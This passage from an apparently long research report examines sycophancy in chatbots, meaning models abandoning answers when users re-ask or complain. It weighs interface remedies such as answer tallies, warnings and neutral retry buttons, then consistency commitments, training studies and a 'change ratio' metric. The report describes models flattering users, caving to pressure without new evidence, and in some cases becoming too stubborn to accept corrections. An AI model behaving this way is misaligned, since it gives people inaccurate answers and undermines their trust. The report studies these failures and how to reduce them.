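| Notice that an answer changed without new evidence | Forgotten noes and the stopping rule | None known |
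| Stated probability | Agreement rates and the stopping rule | Yes, but not with re-asking |
| Warning about sycophancy | The user's estimate of the agreement rates | Yes |

### A tally of earlier answers

The interface could show a line under each new answer that lists all the answers so far, such as "3 answers so far: no, no, yes". With the standard chatbot and even starting odds, a tenant who counts only the third answer is 80% sure the answer is yes. If she reads the line and counts all three, she is 20% sure, which is the warranted figure.

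The tally would help even if she gave the noes less than full weight. If users gave each no half weight, average belief inflation among those who ask up to five times and get a yes would fall from 20 points to 9.

The closest evidence comes from a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025). Sixteen people used ChatGPT to answer factual and maths questions, then tried follow-up prompts on the same questions, such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". Participants gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some became more confident because ChatGPT kept repeating an answer, and others became less confident because it changed one. A tally would make repeated and changed answers easier to see, so it could also make users too confident when the model repeats a mistake.

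### What chat products show now

Current products come close to a tally without providing one. According to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, Gemini users can regenerate only the latest answer in a chat and can switch between its versions with arrows. ChatGPT has a similar selector with a counter, such as 2/5. According to a reply to Tommy30 in *Version switcher arrows missing*, the selector appears only in the web browser and the desktop app.

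The selector has also been unreliable. In the thread *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, a user complained in February 2026 that older versions could not be accessed and that exported chats contained only the visible answer. Another post in the thread noted that searches still found text from older versions, which suggests a display fault rather than deletion. Some users want older versions for other reasons. In *Bring back previous-version toggles after "Try again"*, ChamJohn5 asked for a "View previous generations" option to help with writing and coding.

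A counter that reads 3/3 shows how many answers there were but not what they were. If the tenant knows she stopped at the first yes, she can work out that the other two were noes. A friend who sees only a screenshot of the yes can't tell whether the hidden answers were two noes, one of each, or two yeses, which would warrant 20%, 80% and 98.5% confidence in the yes, respectively.

GitLab's *Manual Retry for Duo Chat Responses*, a design for a retry button in the company's coding assistant, keeps every attempt and lets the user move between them with arrows. When the conversation continues, the model receives only the attempt on display. This helps because a list of rejected "no" answers would show the model which answer the user wants. It may therefore be best to show the tally to the user but not to the model.

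### Several answers at once

If the software shows three answers side by side, the user can't stop at the first yes, and any noes stay visible. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's output. Some passages named the United Kingdom, which was correct, and others named Germany.

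When passages disagreed, readers rated the AI as less capable but did somewhat better on questions about the text. The improvement was significant for readers of two passages but not for readers of three.

Disagreement among the passages also made people less likely to follow the AI. Among those whose first answer differed from the AI's, 95% switched to its answer when there was only one passage or all the passages agreed. When one of three passages dissented, 70% switched to the majority's answer. But people did not become more discerning. In these cases, by Lee and colleagues' counts, 71% switched to a correct majority and 69% to a wrong one. These figures come from a single question, and only 16 people faced a wrong majority that contradicted their own answer.

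*More Isn't Always Better* found a similar trade-off across many questions. Its 348 participants made predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from one, three or five simple AI models. Each model was right 70% of the time. The results for panels of three on the income task show the effect of one model disagreeing with the other two.

| Result on the income task | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
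|---|---|---|
| Change in confidence (scale of 0 to 6) | 3.90 to 4.41 | 3.47 to 3.26 |
| People who were wrong and switched to a correct majority | 90% | 46% |
| People who were right and held out against a wrong majority | 21% | 60% |

People become less confident when they see a no beside the yeses, but dissent helps them keep wrong beliefs as well as right ones. On two of the three tasks, participants made slightly more accurate predictions with three advisers than with one. Five advisers gave no further benefit. When five advisers split three to two, participants' accuracy did not improve significantly on any task.

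The researchers had picked these advisers partly because their predictions differed. Answers from one chatbot share more errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence. If the standard chatbot gives ten yeses and the tenant treats them as independent, she will calculate odds of over a million to one in favor of yes. She should be 94% sure if the correlation between answers (ρ) is 0.5, and only 86% sure if it is 0.8.

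In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people, mostly graduate students, one answer from GPT-4 and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. They found no significant differences in trust, but the study was too small to rule out a difference. Some participants took similar answers as a sign of reliability. One of the questions was a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. In one set of ten answers reproduced in the paper, eight begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family and so cannot have an elder brother. A tally would have shown her leading eight to two.

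### A neutral "check this again" button

An ordinary regenerate button already hides some of what the user wants from the model. Amazon's Cloudscape design guidelines distinguish it from typing "try again". The button sends the model exactly the same input, while the typed words are a new request that the model interprets in context. If the user regenerates an earlier answer, the software also removes every later message, including any complaints. But her original wording and everything she said before it remain.

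A neutral button would go further. It would turn "He has to return it within 14 days, right?" into "Must a landlord return a deposit within 14 days?" and ask that in a fresh chat with memory switched off. Dubois and colleagues found that such rewording reduces sycophancy, but they tested models, not people using a button. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an early AI version of the search engine Bing sometimes did something similar, changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons".

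If the button improved the agreement rates from the agreeable model's (0.95 and 0.90) to the standard chatbot's, a yes on the first press would justify 80% confidence instead of 51%. But the tenant could still keep pressing until she got a yes. A safer button would ask a fixed number of times and show every answer.

### Broader answers and links to sources

Software can also broaden the answer without changing the question. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got the most relevant answer the chatbot could give, and the other half got an answer covering several points of view. The people who got broader answers ended with more positive views of ageing and found the answers just as useful and relevant. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button.

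Simply searching again did not have this effect. In a study of 130 people, those who searched twice for the health effects of caffeine ended up at least as close to their original beliefs as those who searched once.

These studies measured whether people's beliefs changed but didn't measure whether they became more accurate. Leung and Urminsky warn that broader results can confuse people who want a specific fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening hours. A deposit deadline is also a specific fact, so the tenant probably needs a link to the law more than a range of views.

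Kim and colleagues tested links in a larger experiment where 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with an AI's help. When the AI explained its answers, as chatbots usually do, adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 83% to 77%. Agreement with right answers stayed about the same, at 78% without links and 80% with them. This is a better result than Lee and colleagues found, since disagreement in their study weakened trust in right and wrong answers alike. The benefit of links was small partly because 189 of the 308 people never clicked one.

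### A notice that the answer has changed

When the chatbot changes its answer because the user complained, the software could display a message such as "This answer differs from the last one, and you have not added any new information." A tally of answers would not be enough, because a yes that follows a complaint may be no evidence at all. The display also needs to show how the user obtained each answer.

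Users may need such a notice because they often miss sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people worked on problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and largely failed to notice the difference. One participant did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own questions. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who had noticed ChatGPT reversing itself. These users had chosen to discuss sycophancy, so they may be unusually alert to it.

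Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that a visible contradiction in the AI's explanation helps people reject a wrong answer, but only a little. In one such explanation, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted them, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

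The software would also have to detect new evidence. If it missed a relevant fact in the user's message, the notice would cast doubt on a sound correction. Evidence can also change without the user typing anything. GitLab's retry button, for example, fetches the latest version of any file the question refers to, so a new answer may be based on updated file contents.

### A stated probability

Suppose the chatbot would say yes to the tenant's question one time in five. If it displayed "20% yes" every time, she would gain little by asking again. But the rate at which the model says yes can differ from the probability that yes is the correct legal answer. As calculated earlier, even a 90% rate can justify less than 80% confidence when answers share errors. The software would also have to generate many answers to estimate the rate. If the model instead states its confidence in each answer, that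 number may vary between tries, and the tenant can keep the yes with the highest confidence.

People respond only a little to such numbers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their decisions was 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the AI's reliability without improving their decisions. Users still couldn't tell which answers were wrong among those with the same score.

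Some people also react in ways that no formula for updating beliefs would predict. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) studied how an AI's detail and confidence affect its readers. In 28.7% of responses, a belief grew stronger after the AI confirmed it. In 19.3%, people moved away from the AI's position, sometimes even though it had agreed with them.

### Warnings about sycophancy

A warning leaves the chatbot unchanged and asks the user to trust its yes less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this in a preregistered experiment. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no banner, and the others saw one of these throughout the conversation:

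- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- a warning that the chatbot is an AI and may take the user's side even when the user is wrong
- the second banner plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and their willingness to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither significantly changed how much people thought they were in the right or whether they intended to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar finding about overconfidence in political discussions. Real users seem to benefit less from a warning than the ideal reasoner that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

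The warnings may still have influenced people's judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter, and their results for the two explicit warnings are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 in how right people felt. They also gave everyone a sycophantic chatbot, so the study can't show whether the same banner would make people distrust a chatbot that gives sound answers.

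### Ways round a tally, and what it costs

A tally covers only the answers that the software can connect. Users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* compared ChatGPT with Claude, Gemini, web searches and books. This is sensible if they count every answer, but it also lets a user start a new tally that omits her earlier noes. She may not need another product to do this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced in October that people can switch between two accounts in the mobile app, each with its own chats and memory. If the tenant gets two noes in one account and a yes in the other, the second would show "1 answer so far: yes". That could mislead her more than having no tally, because it looks complete.

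To close these gaps, a company would have to recognise the same question in different words and keep a record across chats. Such a record raises privacy concerns, since the questions someone keeps repeating may reveal fears about her health, money or marriage. A tally limited to one chat, or stored only on the user's device, would expose less, but it would miss questions repeated in other chats or on other devices.

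Companies may also have little reason to remind users of unwelcome answers. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic AI again. Broader answers may be easier for companies to adopt, because Leung and Urminsky's participants found them just as useful.

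## Consistency commitments and other changes to the model

A tally or notice can show the tenant that an answer has changed, but it leaves the model as easy to sway as before. Developers could instead change the model so that it gives her a different answer only when there is a reason to.

### What the model undertakes to do

A consistency commitment is a model's undertaking to keep its stated answer when a user asks again, unless she supplies new evidence or the model finds an error. It works like this:

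1. With its first answer, the model states how confident it is and what would change its mind.
2. When the user asks again, the model rechecks its answer. If it has no new evidence and finds no error, it repeats the answer and the original confidence.
3. If it changes the answer, it names the evidence or the error responsible.

Suppose the tenant asks whether her landlord must return the deposit within 14 days. The model answers no, with 80% confidence, and says that a law or lease clause with a 14-day limit would change its answer. She asks "Are you sure?" and then tells it that it is wrong. Each time, the model rechecks, finds no reason to change its answer, and repeats it. When she pastes in a clause from her lease that promises the deposit within 14 days, the model switches to yes and cites the clause. Without a commitment, the same model might have apologised after her second message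 and switched to yes without giving a reason.

Insistence and annoyance don't count as evidence. A message such as "My lawyer says it's 14 days" is harder to classify, because the model can't check it. If the model gives the lawyer's opinion as its reason for changing its answer, the tenant's friend can at least see what the new answer is based on.

With the standard chatbot (q1 = 0.8, q0 = 0.2) and even starting odds, the first no lowers her confidence to 20%. The repeated noes add no evidence, so her confidence should stay at 20%.

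Suppose the earlier 1,000 users with true claims and 1,000 with false ones each ask up to five times and stop at the first yes. If the answers are independent, nearly all of the first group and 672 of the second get a yes. If the model commits to always keeping its first answer, 800 of the first group and 200 of the second do. If everyone believes the last answer they hear, the commitment raises the number who end up right from 1,328 of the 2,000 to 1,600.

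The model can stick to an earlier answer only if it has a record of that answer. It has one when the tenant argues in the same chat, but not when she regenerates the answer or opens a new chat. Developers could therefore combine several methods: instructing the model, showing it its earlier answer, giving it a memory across chats, and training it. No published experiment seems to have tested the whole commitment, but several have tested parts of it.

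### Telling the model not to change without a reason

An instruction is the easiest method to use, but the little evidence about it is discouraging. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small, openly available models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Instructing one of them, Qwen3-4B, not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect. The model abandoned 7.3% of its right answers with the instruction and 7.9% without it, and corrected 14.2% of its wrong answers with the instruction and 13.4% without it. Lee allowed only very short replies in this test, which left the model little room to look for a reason.

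In Tran's trivia test, the model changed fewer of both its right and wrong answers when given a similar instruction, so the instruction may have made it more resistant to changing its answers in general.

Other instructions can make a model easier to sway. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) challenged GPT-4o with a series of eight messages, including an insult, an appeal to expertise and a false suggestion. The model's accuracy averaged 71% with the default instructions, but 64% when the instructions described a friendly user.

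### Showing the model its earlier answer

Software could show the model its first answer whenever the tenant presses the regenerate button. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested the effect of showing a model its earlier answer. They gave Gemma 3 12B, an openly available Google model, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. A second message either showed the model its first answer or hid it. The message also described another AI, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, which agreed, disagreed or gave no opinion. The researchers made up this AI and its advice.

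The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the model got no advice, it never changed its answer. So keeping the first answer visible would probably prevent most of the chance changes when the tenant regenerates.

However, showing the model its answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, even though the display contained no information about latitudes. This is belief inflation in the model itself. A committed model should therefore repeat its original confidence, because a new estimate may be higher without any new evidence.

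The model also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule warranted, while supporting advice changed it by roughly the right amount. When the answer was visible, opposing advice still had about twice the warranted effect, after Kumaran and colleagues adjusted for the confidence boost from displaying the answer.

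With two possible answers, a rational model would switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeded its own confidence. An adviser who is right 50% of the time should therefore never change the model's mind. But with its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time for such an adviser whenever its confidence was below 77%. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, it did so whenever its confidence was below 96%.

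Showing the model its earlier answer makes it overconfident when nobody objects, but it still overreacts to objections. GPT-4o had the same two biases. These models are old, and the advice was presented as coming from an AI with a known accuracy, so a current model may react differently to a tenant's complaint.

Li and colleagues' method, confidence-aware response generation, estimates the model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities the model gives to the answer's words. It then adds that estimate beside each earlier answer in the conversation. Over the eight challenges, accuracy averaged 74.8%, compared with 71.3% for ordinary GPT-4o. The study was designed to follow questions that the model answered correctly at first, so it can't show whether the method also preserves errors.

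A confidence figure doesn't fully show how easily an answer will change. In *Room to Reconsider*, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence, even with plenty of room to reply. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It measures a belief's stability by how often the model would still hold that belief after assuming, one at a time, other statements the model doesn't reject.

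A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable. Dies and colleagues tested 12 models on three subjects and compared beliefs that a model held with similar confidence. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs changed more when the model was repeatedly challenged. However, a false belief can also be stable if the model's other mistaken beliefs support it.

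### Remembering the answer in other chats

If the tenant opens a new chat, the model can keep its commitment only if the product stores the question, the answer, the stated confidence and what would change the answer, and recognises the question when it is reworded. There seems to be no published test of such a memory.

The stored record should contain the model's answers but not the tenant's complaints, because the studies of memory profiles described earlier suggest that information about the user can make a model agree with the user more. The record should also be dated, since the law may change.

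The main danger is that a stored mistake would follow the tenant into every new chat. A small experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They asked a model which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then showed it the wrong answer as if it were its own. Averaged over the different kinds of advice it received, the model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, so it kept an obvious error about a quarter of the time. A model may keep more errors on legal questions, which are harder to recheck.

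### Training the model to hold its answer

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the user pressures it. Training a model to match its own first answers would also teach it to keep the wrong ones. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, avoided this by teaching models to keep only correct answers. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply in a pair over the other.

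Researchers trained four small, openly available models on four sets of questions. They then separately tested the models' ability to keep a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one and their ability to correct a wrong answer after reading a note with supporting evidence.

The training made models give in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the model also became worse at learning from evidence on at least one measure, though sometimes by only one or two percentage points. The largest loss was on a fact-checking task, where Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 points less often but used evidence to correct its errors 54 points less often. Qwen3-8B already resisted pressure well, but after the training it gave in more often on all four question sets.

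Ma and colleagues then trained the models on examples where they should hold their answer and examples where they should accept evidence. Both abilities improved in 9 of the 16 combinations, so this training can improve both but doesn't do so reliably. On questions about obscure people and things, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 47 points less often and corrected its errors from evidence 14 points more often.

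One likely reason is that giving in and learning from evidence use many of the same parts of the model. On one set of questions, Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons most closely linked to each behaviour. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons were on both lists. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a similar side effect from removing a tiny set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The removal greatly reduced sycophancy in openly available models but also made them less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

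A fix for one kind of pressure may not work for another. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, disabling a few components greatly reduced agreement with users' stated opinions and left factual accuracy largely intact. But responses to pushback without content, such as "Are you sure?", relied on a different mechanism.

Even before training, all four models in Ma and colleagues' study learned less from evidence that came from the user. Qwen3-8B corrected 54% of its errors after a message that introduced the note as a reference, but only 40% when the same text began with "I think". The tenant should therefore paste in the lease clause as a document rather than state its contents as her own view.

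A research group at A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, has also trained a model on both kinds of example. Its test, DuET-PD, measures whether a model resists misleading arguments and accepts correct ones. According to A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on factual questions fell from 55.85% to 27.32% after three rounds of misleading arguments. But Nancy Chen, one of the researchers, warns that training can also make a model too stubborn, and mentions chatbots that wouldn't back down when users corrected them about the current year.

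After the A*STAR group trained Llama 3.1 8B on a balanced mix of misleading and corrective arguments, the model's accuracy under misleading arguments rose from 4.21% to 76.54%. When the arguments were correct, the trained model changed its position 70.33% of the time. The group gives no comparable figure for the model before training, so it isn't clear whether the training made it more or less open to correction.

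### What is lost when answers stop varying

A consistency commitment keeps the model's first answer in place, whether it is right or wrong. The model then corrects a wrong answer only if it finds the error or someone supplies evidence, and users who were wrongly told yes have little reason to look for evidence.

Ideally, the model would keep its answer only when the answer was correct. Lee tried to approximate this with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes and can make it more likely to keep its answer. Lee applied steering only when the model's internal state suggested that the answer was correct. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when the answer key was used to decide when to steer. How selective a commitment can be is therefore limited by how well the model can recognize its own mistakes.

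If a model always repeats itself, the tenant also can't tell how close the question was. She loses a lot of information if the answers would have been independent, since the majority of five answers from the standard chatbot is then right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single answer. She loses very little if the answers would mostly have shared the same errors.

The model could recover some of this information by answering several times, out of the user's sight, before it commits. Suppose it produces four noes and one yes, tells the tenant the count, and commits to no. If the correlation between answers (ρ) is 0.5, she should be 31% sure of her claim, compared with 20% after a single no. She learns that the question is closer than one answer would suggest, and she can't keep asking until she gets a yes and then stop.

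### Judging a model by which answers it changes

A model that rarely changes its answer may be resisting pressure or ignoring its mistakes. A better yardstick compares how often it changes wrong answers and right ones:

change ratio = chance of changing a wrong first answer / chance of changing a right first answer

For the tenant, the change ratio is the likelihood ratio of a switch from no to yes, because the first no was wrong if her claim is true and right if it is false. The discerning, compliant and contrary models described earlier have change ratios of 4, 1 and 0.25. When a question has more than two possible answers, only changes from wrong to right should count in the numerator, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't help.

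Lee's study provides the counts needed to calculate the ratio, and a rule for judging it. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy after pushback is then

(1 − a) × c − a × k

This is positive when the change ratio, c / k, is greater than the odds that the first answer was right, a / (1 − a). A model that is more accurate to begin with therefore needs a higher change ratio. The standard chatbot is right 80% of the time, so its ratio would have to exceed 4.

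The next table applies this to two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and ARC (school science). Lee limited how many tokens (small pieces of text) the model could write in reply to the challenge.

| Model and questions | Longest reply (tokens) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
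| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | 1.5 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | 3.2 | 1.9 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 1.7 | 2.4 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | 3.4 | 2.4 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 21.3% | 3.6% | 5.9 | 6.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | 14 | 6.1 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 36.8% | 12.8% | 2.9 | 3.3 | −1.2 |

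All three gains are statistically significant, but of the losses, only Qwen3-8B's is. With more room to reply, the Qwen models corrected far more of their errors and abandoned few or no additional right answers. This supports a commitment that lets the model recheck its work over one that only tells it to repeat itself. Lee tested only small models and one kind of challenge, so larger models may have different ratios.

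The ratio also varies widely among larger models. In Saadat and Nemzer's counts for "Are you sure?", it ranges from 0.17 for GPT-5.2 to 19 for Gemini 3 Pro. For the model that A*STAR's researchers trained, it is at least 3 if both published figures come from the same questions, although the researchers challenged right and wrong answers with different arguments.

The first two rows of the table show why a low rate of change is a poor target. Qwen3-4B went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on about 10% of the questions with short replies and about 24% with long replies. Long replies raised accuracy by 5.7 points and short replies slightly lowered it, yet a test that rewarded stability would score the short replies higher.

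Some tests do reward stability in this way. Li and colleagues score a model by how long it keeps its correct answers, with extra weight on the early rounds, so a model that never changed any answer would get the highest score. OLMo-2 7B behaved like this when Lee made it answer the challenge without reasoning, abandoning none of its right answers and correcting none of its wrong ones.

The change ratio can also mislead if a model rarely changes its answer. In one test, strong steering cut the share of right answers that Qwen3-4B abandoned from 6.1% to zero, which makes the ratio infinite. But the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy stayed the same. Developers should report the share of wrong answers corrected alongside the ratio.

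They also need to score the model's final answer, not its tone. OLMo-2 7B began 80% of its long replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. A tenant who read only the first words might think the model had agreed with her.

A fair test of a commitment would send the same four messages after both right and wrong first answers: a neutral request to answer again, a complaint, a document that settles the question, and an irrelevant document. The neutral request would show how many changes happen by chance. The irrelevant document is included because Tran found that such material can make models abandon correct answers. A model that keeps its commitment should correct most of its errors after the document that settles the question, and should almost never change a right answer after any of the four messages.
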